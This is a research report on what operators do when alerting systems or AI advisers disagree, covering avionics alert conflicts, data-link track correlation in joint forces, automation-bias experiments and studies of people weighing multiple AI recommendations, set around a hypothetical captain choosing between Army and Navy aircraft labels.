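A conflict can also be hard to notice when two alarms both warn of danger but call for opposite responses. Dorneich, Ververs and Good (2001), in *Design and Evaluation of an Integrated Avionics Alerting System*, reproduce a pilot's report of a departure from LaGuardia airport in New York. The airliner was climbing through cloud at about 1,000 feet when its collision-avoidance system, TCAS, called for a descent of more than 2,000 feet per minute to avoid another aircraft. The crew obeyed, and at 900 feet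 a separate system warned that the airliner was too close to the ground. For a while both warnings sounded together. The pilot judged a possible collision with an aircraft better than a certain one with the ground, and ordered the climb to resume.

Dorneich and colleagues regard both warnings as valid. According to a simplified account in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), TCAS projects both a climb and a descent, with an assumed pilot delay of five seconds, and selects the one that gives more vertical separation from the other aircraft. The ground-warning system has a different purpose, and the two systems had no shared way to reconcile their alerts.

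At LaGuardia, the ground-warning system was silent when TCAS first ordered the descent, so the crew had no conflict to notice until they caused one by obeying. Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Initial efforts toward identifying aviation alerting system dissonance*, found a similar risk between TCAS and a proposed system that would warn pilots of conflicts with other aircraft. In some geometries, a pilot who acted on the proposed system's alert could then receive an undesirable order from TCAS.

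To find such traps, Song and Kuchar model the aircraft's continuous motion together with the sudden changes in alert level. They start from a disaster, such as hitting the ground, and calculate backwards to find the states from which the aircraft could reach it, a method called backward reachability analysis. This identifies the states in which conflicting alerts can lead to disaster, which they call dangerous dissonance space. The same order to descend is far more dangerous at a lower height. At 2,000 feet per minute, an airliner at 900 feet reaches the ground in 27 seconds, while one at 9,000 feet takes four and a half minutes.

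Designers can then change the thresholds or how the operator responds, as Song and Kuchar (2003) propose in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. avoidance and mitigation*. Kuchar also considers switching one system off in certain phases of flight, or giving each system its own set of objects to watch. A joint command could do the latter by assigning the Army and Navy systems separate sectors of airspace. But an aircraft that crossed the boundary might then change from threat to non-threat without changing its behavior, and Kuchar wants designers to prevent this kind of jump.

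Merging the systems would remove visible disagreements, but it could also remove useful warnings. Starke (2015), an aircraft captain, argues that if engineers connect two collision-warning systems and harmonise their alerts, one system's failure to detect a conflict may suppress the other's alert. He would keep the systems independent and set an order of priority between them. This is a good reason to preserve both outputs at the port, if the captain there knows enough about the systems to interpret a disagreement.

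### Duplicate tracks and conflicting identities on data links

Joint data links already have procedures for part of this work. When an Army radar and a ship's radar detect the same aircraft, the network could display it twice. Correlation means deciding that two reports describe one object, and decorrelation means separating wrongly joined reports. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Data Network Operations* (2014), correlation algorithms and rules of reporting responsibility determine which of the units tracking an object reports its location. This reduces duplicates, but the unit that reports the location does not necessarily have the best evidence of the object's identity.

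The manual also assigns people to resolve these disagreements. Each joint task force has one joint interface control officer, who manages its linked networks, normally from the air operations centre or the task force's headquarters. In that officer's cell, a joint track data coordinator is responsible for keeping the network's tracks accurate and current. The coordinator identifies track conflicts, tells the units concerned, and helps to resolve anomalies caused by operator error, poor interoperability or differences in how systems implement the link's messages. A watch officer supervises the cell and directs repairs. Calling this cell would be sensible if the captain at the port had ten minutes instead of one.

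The coordinator is responsible for keeping the data sound and getting conflicts resolved, but authority to declare an aircraft friendly or hostile depends on the commander's orders for the operation. On the Vincennes, for instance, the airliner's first label followed from the joint task force's directives. The post authorized to change an identity can differ between operations, so the captain should learn which one it is before her watch begins.

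How a link fails affects whether anyone notices. Link 11, an older data link, goes down entirely if its control station stops. Link 16 has no control station. It divides every 12 seconds into 1,536 time slots, and planners assign slots to each unit in advance (Air Land Sea Application Center, *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide*, 2000). One unit keeps the time that others use to join, but an established network can run for hours without it.

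This makes Link 16 hard to knock out, but it also allows partial failures. One ship can drop off while the other units keep exchanging tracks, and an operator looking at a screen full of fresh tracks may not notice that the ship is missing. Link 16 radios also need a line of sight, and two units need matching encryption keys to read each other's messages. The operator should therefore check whether the particular unit is on the link and whether its reports are arriving, as well as whether the link is up.

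Without a data link, units can pass tracks by voice, as they did in the Battle of Britain. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* calls this difficult and slow. The Army Study Guide, an unofficial website for soldiers, reproduces a report format for use when Link 11 or its ground version is absent. The sender gives the time, reporting unit, identity, position, track number and heading. The identity is "friendly", "unknown" or "hostile", so a listener who wants the evidence for it has to ask.

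### Ranked targets and courses of action

These procedures work because a track has a number, a position, a time and an identity from a short list. The outputs of AI decision-support systems often lack some of these. If one system ranks a radar site first and another ranks it fifth, the staff have no shared track number to connect the two entries. They may not know whether the two lists cover the same objects, or whether "radar site" refers to the same building in both. The data coordinator's duties in the 2014 manual concern tracks on the data links, which are a different kind of output from a list of targets in a planning tool.

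Scores are also hard to compare because each system may define them differently. Suppose two systems both rate target X 9 for military value and 3 for urgency, and target Y 6 for value and 8 for urgency. One gives value 70% of the weight, so it scores X at 7.2 and Y at 6.6 and ranks X first. The other weights the two equally, so it scores X at 6 and Y at 7 and ranks Y first. The rankings differ because the systems apply different priorities, which are the commander's to set. More intelligence about either target would not resolve the conflict unless it changed the ratings.

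A course of action also has no single date, because its inputs can differ in age. One plan to supply the port may combine this morning's road report with a year-old estimate of the port's fuel, while another combines a year-old road report with this morning's fuel estimate. A time stamp on the finished plan records only when the software produced it, so the date of the oldest input that affects the recommendation would be more useful. Planners also need to know what each plan assumes, since two plans that seem incompatible may both be sound under different assumptions about the weather or the enemy.

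The staff should also ask a language model the same question several times. If one model, given identical files, estimates anywhere from 12 to 20 days of fuel at the port, a five-day difference between two models may be only random variation. Repeating the question cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, so someone still has to check the figure against the fuel records.

Song and Kuchar's method is harder to apply here because it requires the analyst to describe each system's alerting boundary. That is straightforward when an engineer has written "less than 10 kilometres" into the software. A machine-learning classifier also has a boundary, but no engineer wrote it explicitly. Testers can estimate it by giving the classifier many slightly different inputs and recording where its answer changes. The estimate will be weakest for situations unlike those they tested, and a software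 update may move the boundary.

### A short order of checks

The following order of checks is a synthesis of the sources above, not a published or tested procedure. It starts with the checks an operator can usually make fastest.

1. Ask whether the difference changes the next action. If both outputs lead to another IFF challenge, send it. If the systems' known thresholds predict the difference, watch for the second alert to arrive on time.
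2. Confirm that both outputs describe the same object. Compare position, height and course at the same moment, and read them out over the radio along with the track number. For AI outputs, compare coordinates as well as names.
3. Ask how old the evidence is for each label or recommendation, and repeat the check if there is time.
4. Ask what each label or score means, including the threshold or weights behind it.
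5. Look for a fault by checking each system against an object whose identity is certain, and ask the interface control cell about known problems.
6. Compare how the systems reached their answers. This may need an engineer, and it will often have to wait until after the event.

Operators should learn about known faults at the watch handover, before they run any of these checks. That did not happen on Gettysburg.

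The captain at the port has time for the first three checks at most, and she can combine the second and third in one call to the ship. She should read out the aircraft's current position and height, then ask whether the ship has tracked that same aircraft continuously since the IFF reply. A confident "yes" would mean that the Navy's label, though old, probably still applies, and a "no" would leave that in doubt. If the ship does not answer in time, she has to weigh the two labels without knowing why they differ.

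## Why operators tend to follow the system they know

If the ship does not answer, the captain at the port will probably base her advice to the commander on the Army system's label. The system has been right for most of her six years with it and usually agrees with her own reading of the situation, which may lead her to trust it. She can also read its display at a glance, and she may have seen its label first. If she turns out to be wrong, her own service is unlikely to blame her for believing its equipment.

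These explanations call for different remedies. A captain who trusts the Army system because of its record might change her mind if she saw the Navy system's record. If she relies on the Army system because she can read it quickly, seeing that record will not help her much, and she needs more practice on the Navy system's screen.

To show that familiarity itself causes the choice, researchers would have to randomly assign operators to train on one of two equally accurate systems, then make the systems disagree. If each group followed the system it had trained on, familiarity would be the cause. None of the experiments below used this design. Most gave people a single aid or adviser, so applying their results to two rival systems requires some inference.

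### Past success

Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists who worked with NASA in the 1990s, led the founding experiments on automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the best known of them, which the group published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. Each kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them the gauges and map never were.

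Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

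The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so doing so was reasonable for someone too busy to check, but a poor policy when the correct answer was on the same screen.

The students underrated the aid, which is the opposite of what we would expect if its past success explained these errors. They guessed that it gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They all remembered that the gauges were accurate, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions. Beliefs about the aid's record did play some part, because students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. (Skitka reports the opposite in her text, but the correlations in her table are negative.) Those correlations come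 from only 39 people and do not show whether the doubt or the checking came first.

Later work fits the idea that a good record makes people check less. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in Kahn and colleagues' West Point study, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The accurate aid can still lead to fewer wrong decisions. If one system errs once in 100 tracks and another errs ten times, an operator who never checks the first makes one wrong decision, while a wary operator who catches eight of the second system's errors makes two.

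An operator's good experience with her own system can mislead her in another way, because most of that experience comes from easy cases. Suppose the Army and Navy systems each label the same 1,000 aircraft friendly or hostile. They agree on 950 and are right about all of them. They disagree on the other 50, and the Army system is right about 15 of those. The Army system has then been right 96.5% of the time, so its operator has good reason to trust it, but it is wrong in 70% of the cases where she has to choose between the two. No experiment described here tested whether operators confuse a system's overall accuracy with its accuracy when the systems disagree. The mistake would be easy to make, since staffs seldom keep a separate count of disagreements.

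### Agreement taken as a sign of accuracy

Operators often never learn which label was right, for example when an aircraft turns away and nobody finds out who was flying it. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied how people judge advisers when they don't learn the right answer. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and chose the one with more dots. They rated their confidence, heard advice from one of four simulated advisers, and could then revise their answer. The advisers differed in how often they were right and in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest received no feedback.

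People who received no feedback could still tell better advisers from worse ones. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that these people used their own judgment in place of the correct answer. They trusted an adviser more after agreement and less after disagreement, especially when they felt sure of themselves. This works reasonably well if people are right more often than not and their errors are unrelated to the adviser's.

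When the errors are related, the method overrates advisers who make the same mistakes. Suppose the captain is right about 70% of aircraft, the Navy system is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Now suppose the Army system is also right about 70% of the time, but was built on the assumptions she learned in training. Out of 100 aircraft, she and the system are both right about 65 and both wrong about 25, so they agree on 90. If she judges the systems by agreement alone, she will estimate that the Army system is 90% accurate and the Navy system 62%, although the Navy system is better. More experience will make her more confident in these estimates unless someone tells her the right answers.

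Pescetelli and Yeung ran two further experiments in which the advice was not independent of the participant's judgments. As they had expected, trust then developed differently with and without feedback. So there is laboratory evidence that people use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy and that shared errors distort their trust. It is still conjecture that this happens between an officer and her service's software, because the advisers in the first experiment had human faces and voices and the volunteers had no history with them. But a joint staff has both conditions that cause the problem, since feedback is scarce and people from one service have learned the same assumptions as the engineers who built its systems.

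### Displays that are easy to read

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the student experiment as a warning about automation's "seductively comforting displays". However, every student with the aid saw the same display, so the results cannot show whether a clearer or more familiar one would have attracted more trust.

Operators have good reason to prefer a display they can read reliably. If the Navy's label is right 80% of the time but the captain misreads the Navy screen one time in five, she gets the right answer 68% of the time, including the cases where her misreading cancels the system's error. An Army label that is right 70% of the time, and that she never misreads, is then the better source for her. A Navy officer who reads the Navy screen reliably should prefer the Navy label.

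The nearest experimental evidence is about task difficulty. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tails. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones with seven or ten seconds to answer. After most answers, the experimenters presented advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and the participant could keep or change the answer. When the experimenters hid more of the aircraft, participants became about three percentage points more likely to change their answer. This suggests that people rely a little more on another source when they can't see clearly for themselves. Operators who struggle with an unfamiliar screen may rely on the familiar one for the same reason, though this is a plausible guess.

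### Anchoring on the first output

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right, so it should have contradicted the participant about half the time. Participants therefore changed their answer in at most about 46% of the rounds in which the advice contradicted them.

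That looks like anchoring, but the first answer was also the participant's own. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers 18% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with more than 25% for people who had got none right. The more accurate group seem to have kept their answers partly because they thought they were good at the task, and many of them were. The experiment did not vary which of two machine outputs came first. On a real staff, the familiar system's output will often come first because the operator is already watching that screen, so anchoring and familiarity would both favor it. An instructor could separate the two effects by showing half the operators the other service's label first. If operators favor the first label whichever service it comes from, the layout of the desk matters more than their background.

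### Safety from blame

In the student experiment, students who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task made more errors. The correlation between this feeling and following wrong instructions was 0.66, the strongest Skitka reports. But she asked about responsibility after the flights, so students who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found a more complicated result among professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998). Pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits flew simulated flights with chances to make both kinds of error. Making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming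 signals that had never appeared, so an operator may sincerely give a wrong account of why she trusted a screen.

It is still conjecture that an officer follows her own service's system because it protects her from blame, and fear of blame could also push her the other way. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful action more than equally harmful inaction. For the captain, firing on a friendly aircraft is the harmful action, so fear of blame might lead her to accept the Navy's "friendly" label and wait. Her choice depends largely on what her superiors have punished before.

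### When experience lowers trust

Operators can also learn to doubt a system they know well. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. As the alert gave more false alarms, the pilots complied with it less, and their tracking improved. An Army captain whose system has misidentified airliners as hostile for six years may therefore dismiss a warning that a newcomer would take seriously.

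A poor record in one system could also damage trust in others, though this is conjecture. Suppose a cockpit has several gauges, each with an automated aid, and one of the aids often makes mistakes. A pilot who judged each aid separately would go on trusting a perfect one, while a pilot who judged the aids as a group would treat it much like the faulty one.

If the captain judged the two systems together in the same way, a well-known failure of the Navy's system could make her trust the Army's less too, instead of making her return to it. But the pilot's aids are all parts of one cockpit, while the two services' systems look different and come from different organisations, which may make it easier to judge each on its own record.

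### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier international survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

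Each participant identified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the experimenters described it as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
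| Answers changed after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Wrong AI advice followed in easier rounds (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |

The study's text gives the rate of changed answers as 0.065 for cadets and 0.116 for civilians, but its tables of descriptive statistics give 0.14 and 0.23. The most likely explanation is that the text divides the changes after each kind of advice by all the rounds with advice of any kind. For civilians, the text gives 0.121 for AI advice and 0.111 for human advice, which add up to 0.232, almost exactly the figure in the table. For cadets, 0.065 and 0.061 add up to 0.126, which is close to 0.14 but does not match it. The paper does not explain the difference. By either measure, cadets changed their answers less often than civilians.

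The cadets also changed more of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%, by the text's measure) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. The civilians showed no significant difference on either point. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of better calibration. The response was sensible given the description, but the experimenters chose at random whether advice was right, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate. The result shows that a reputation for being well tested influences cadets. If an operator regards her own service's system as the properly tested one, the same habit could strengthen her default trust in it, whether or not the reputation is deserved.

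The finding on algorithm aversion also calls for caution. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, but these percentages seem to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The trial counts, 516 for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, are about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice. The advice would have been correct in about half of those rounds, so rates near 45% would mean that participants "rejected" correct advice about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of cadets who were usually right to begin with. The study is better evidence about following wrong advice than about refusing good advice.

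Using the same count, the paper also reports that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The estimates in the table above are more useful because they cover only the rounds in which the advice was wrong.

It is uncertain why the cadets did better. West Point selects its students, so attendance was not random. The cadets were better at the task from the start, and civilians who were right about half the time in practice had less reason to trust themselves. The gap remains after the researchers adjust for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and knowledge of AI, but they cannot adjust for every difference between cadets and civilians. The civilians were also surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries.

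The participants saw one adviser at a time and had not used any of them for long, so the study did not test a familiar system against an unfamiliar one. It also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn studied how general knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined quiz answers, experience with AI products and programming, and exposure to the subject into one index. People at the bottom of the index had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those at the top. For exposure alone, which they call familiarity, the corresponding figures were 19%, 29% and 22%.

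They interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In this account, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, beginners trust it too much, and experts judge it better. The curve fits that explanation, but it shows only how often people changed their answers, not whether the changes were correct. Its upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. Some separate evidence suggests that knowledge improved the choices themselves. Among participants who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

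Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did well partly because they were further along this curve. Their model gives this little support, because knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. But the model fits a straight line, which can miss a curve, so the question is still open.

Knowing about AI is also different from knowing a particular system. The captain may have read a great deal about machine learning without ever seeing the Navy's classifier fail. A Navy petty officer who knows nothing about machine learning may know exactly which kinds of aircraft the classifier gets wrong, and that knowledge is more useful for the decision at the port.

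### On a joint staff

None of these studies compared operators' trust in their own service's system with their trust in another's. A commander can reasonably expect officers to favour the system they know, especially when they are short of time and seldom find out which answer was right, but should not assume they always will, because an officer who has often seen her system fail may favour the other one.

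Adding a second person to the watch may not reduce errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors in the simulator as 48 students flying alone. Reminding people to verify the aid's instructions did not help either, but explaining automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. The second student had the same training as the first and watched the same display while doing multiplication problems. A Navy liaison officer beside the captain would bring different knowledge, and her errors would overlap less with the captain's. That is a reason to choose the second person from the other service, though these experiments did not test it.

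The easiest measure is to keep a log of disagreements between the systems. Each entry needs the two labels, the one the staff followed, who made the choice, which system that person had trained on, and the correct label if anyone later establishes it. The log would give operators the feedback that Pescetelli and Yeung's volunteers lacked, and it would let them judge the Army system by its record in cases where the Navy system disagreed, rather than by a general impression. After enough entries, the staff could see whether its officers favour the familiar system and whether they are wrong to do so.

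## How people decide when AI systems give different answers

Experiments that give people several pieces of advice about the same case are closer to the captain's problem at the port than studies with a single adviser. In those experiments, people follow AI advice more when the sources agree and often less when they disagree, but they hardly get better at telling right advice from wrong.

### What a second opinion changes

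In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked online workers whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model recommended an answer for each review and was right on 15 of them. In the first of three experiments, with 428 people, a control group saw only the AI's answer. Three other groups also saw another worker's answer, which matched the AI's on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

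All three groups followed the AI less than the control group did, whether it was right or wrong. Where the second opinion usually agreed with the AI, people followed its wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often and rejected its right answers about 6 points more often. Because the AI was wrong on five reviews and right on 15, each person avoided about 0.6 mistakes on average but made about 0.9 new ones. The overall change in accuracy was too small to be statistically significant, but Lu and colleagues note that second opinions are more likely to do harm as the AI gets more accurate. If the two shifts stayed the same size, the gains and losses would balance when the AI was right about two-thirds of the time.

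The exchange could change the captain's advice even if it left her accuracy unchanged. If the Navy's label makes her less ready to act on "hostile", she will advise firing on fewer friendly aircraft but let more enemy ones through, and someone has to decide which error is worse.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI, although crowd workers had supplied it. The stated source did not significantly change how much participants relied on the first AI. So the content of a second opinion may matter more than its origin, at least when people have no history with either source, but the captain has worked with one of her systems for six years.

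The third experiment let people request a second opinion by pressing a button, and most of its 336 participants never did. In the group where second opinions usually agreed with the AI, the 31 people who asked at least once followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people who had no button. They did not reject significantly more of its right answers. The result is promising but tentative because those 31 people chose to ask, so they may already have been more careful than the comparison group, even though the two were matched on traits such as age and education.

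All three experiments share a weakness. The median participant finished the first one in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. Few people can read that fast, so many must have skimmed the reviews and used the advice as a shortcut. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a careful analyst would decide, though it may be more relevant to operators in a hurry.

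### Agreement persuades people even when it carries no information

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied larger panels of advisers. Each of the 348 participants made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted a second meeting. They answered each case, read advice from one, three or five AIs, each with a short explanation, and then answered again. Every AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while the participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time.

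People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the tasks. On the income task, they scored 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the median scores were 68% and 64%. There was no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not change accuracy.

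The number of advisers mattered less than whether they agreed. Participants changed their first answer about income 84% of the time when all three AIs contradicted it, but 44% of the time when only two did. The other tasks showed the same pattern, with lower rates of switching. Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are right 93% of the time when they all agree, though these AIs had learned from the same data, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence. But when all three AIs agreed on a wrong answer, people who had started with the right answer about income kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one AI dissented.

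In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 German-speaking people with experience of buying used cars whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed each price from the photographs, from the written specifications, and from both together (the merged answer). Every participant saw the merged answer, and half also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers selected the cars so that the merged answer was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed, so agreement was not a good reason to trust the advice more.

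Participants treated it as confirmation anyway. When the two assessments of a car agreed, showing the assessments raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 71% to 80%, but lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. The four versions of the display compared as follows across all the cars.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
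|---|---|---|---|
| Merged answer only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Merged and separate answers | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Merged answer with explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| All answers with explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

People were more accurate with fuller displays because they followed the AI more, and the AI was better at the task than they were. Even the best group fell well short of the 75% it would have scored by always accepting the merged answer. The same displays would probably have lowered scores if the AI had been less accurate than its users. The gain from showing the separate answers averaged 2.2 points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

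The two separate assessments came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. An Army and a Navy system could also share mistakes if both relied on one ship's radar. An operator who saw two matching labels would have no way to tell whether both were wrong for the same reason.

### What people do with a split

In the car experiment, showing people that the assessments conflicted had almost no effect. They followed correct advice about 69% of the time and rejected wrong advice about 46% of the time, whether or not they could see the conflict. The merged answer was just as accurate on cars with conflicting assessments as on the others, so people had nothing to gain from trusting it less there.

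Mishra and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the conflicts held a useful clue, because people rejected wrong advice more often when the assessments disagreed. The evidence is weak, resting on eight wrongly assessed cars of each kind. People who could not see the disagreement also showed this tendency, perhaps because the cars with conflicting assessments were easier to judge. Participants never learned the right answers, so they could not have discovered what a conflict meant. It remains unknown whether people would use disagreements that actually predicted errors.

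In the panels of AIs, advice still improved accuracy when three AIs split two to one or five split four to one. Only a three-to-two split brought no significant gain in any task, and it left people less confident in their judgments about income and reoffending. Two systems that contradict each other are split even more evenly, with no majority. If they are equally accurate, their labels roughly cancel out, and the captain has to rely on whatever else she knows.

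Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested that kind of even split in *Dissenting Explanations*. They asked 178 people to sort 20 hotel reviews into real and fake. Two models gave opposite answers on every review, and the main model was right on 12. Some participants saw only the main model's answer, with the words that supported it highlighted. Others also saw the second model's answer, highlighted in the same way. People who saw both followed significantly fewer of the main model's wrong answers, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

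People who saw a second model object followed the main model's errors less often than another group, who saw highlighted words both for and against from the main model, so extra information alone does not explain the effect. But if accuracy really stayed level, people must have rejected one more right answer for every wrong one they avoided. They had become more sceptical of the main model but no better at judging its answers, much as in the film-review experiments.

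### Whether people choose the adviser who agrees with them

An operator could also settle a conflict by choosing whichever system supports her own view. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied a related choice in personal and moral advice. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for a presentation. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third argued from the person's values for the opposite option.

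Participants most often chose the third adviser to ask about a similar problem, in 40% of cases, compared with 31% for the adviser who agreed on everything. So people do not always want an adviser to confirm their view. But this preference did not last when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, including drafting messages and acting on their behalf. Choices shifted by about 13 points towards the fully agreeing adviser and away from the one that had argued for the opposite option.

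None of the dilemmas had a right answer, so the experiment did not measure accuracy. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire instead of asking for a decision. The findings are more relevant to planning than to identifying aircraft. A planner may welcome a second, different course of action based on the commander's priorities, but the captain needs to know which label is correct.

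### Four ways to display the conflict

**One merged answer** is the quickest to read and can be better than either input. In the car experiment, people who saw only the merged answer rejected more of its errors than people with fuller displays. But they could also see the photographs and specifications, and they had to wait at least 20 seconds before moving on. An operator who sees only the recommendation has no such check. A merged answer is easiest to defend when the staff has measured its accuracy on cases where the inputs conflict and the operator can open the underlying evidence quickly.

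Showing both answers side by side at least tells the operator that they conflict. It slows people down mainly in difficult cases. Lu and colleagues found that people took longer when second opinions often contradicted the AI, but not significantly longer when they usually agreed. However, people may reject good advice because another answer contradicts it, or accept bad advice because another answer matches it. To avoid the second problem, Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate answers only when they conflict. This hides agreement, but operators who knew how the display worked would soon take a single answer to mean that the sources agreed.

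**Showing both answers with the reason they differ** is the most attractive option for the port, and the least tested. The explanations in the hotel and car experiments supported each answer separately, and none explained why the answers differed. As Mishra and colleagues argue, an account of how a system reached its answer is not additional evidence about the case. A better display might read "Navy: valid IFF reply nine minutes ago. Army: no reply, descending, no matching flight." The captain could read that in a few seconds and would know what to ask the ship. The display would fail if the software could not identify the reason, which is likely when two machine-learning classifiers disagree, or if it gave a wrong reason convincingly.

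**Recording the operator's judgment first** keeps it free of the machines' influence, but people then tend to defend what they have written. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that avoids this by giving disagreements to someone else. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The researchers calculated the results from ten existing datasets rather than running the procedure live. The datasets held more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. The procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten, by about 4.5 points overall.

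The reason is clearest in the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed, about 34 out of 100. The AI was right in 21 of those. People who received its advice in the ordinary way switched to a right answer only 34% of the time but kept their own right answer 80% of the time, so they got about 18 of the 34 cases right. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong, getting about 21 right. Always siding with the AI would have done equally well on these cases, so the gain came from accepting a mostly accurate AI more often. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice.

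The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and that person has to be skilled. When that person was in the bottom third for skill, the procedure did slightly worse than ordinary advice. It also did worse in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

The captain could not easily use this procedure, because she has been watching the Army's label and her judgment is no longer independent of it. A Navy officer who saw the raw track and neither label could break the tie, but finding and briefing her could take the whole minute. The procedure is better suited to a target list or a supply plan, for which a staff may have an hour. For the aircraft, showing both labels with the age and basis of each seems better, although this view is based more on the causes of past conflicts than on any experiment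 with displays.

### From volunteers to trained crews

None of these experiments used military crews, set a deadline for decisions, or tested people who had long experience with one of two rival systems. The participants also risked little, since a wrong guess about a used car harmed nobody. Half the cars were overpriced, whereas hostile aircraft are rare in most airspace, so a crew starts with a much stronger expectation about the answer than the participants did.

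The best evidence on skill comes from Berger and colleagues, whose data include dermatologists and doctors who perform colonoscopies. Their procedure beat ordinary advice by 8 points for the least skilled third of people and by 1.9 points for the most skilled. In one group of dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain AI advice, while independent judgments would have raised accuracy by 3 points. Crews may also be harder to sway than civilians, as the West Point cadets were, which would protect them from bad advice but also lead them to reject some good advice.

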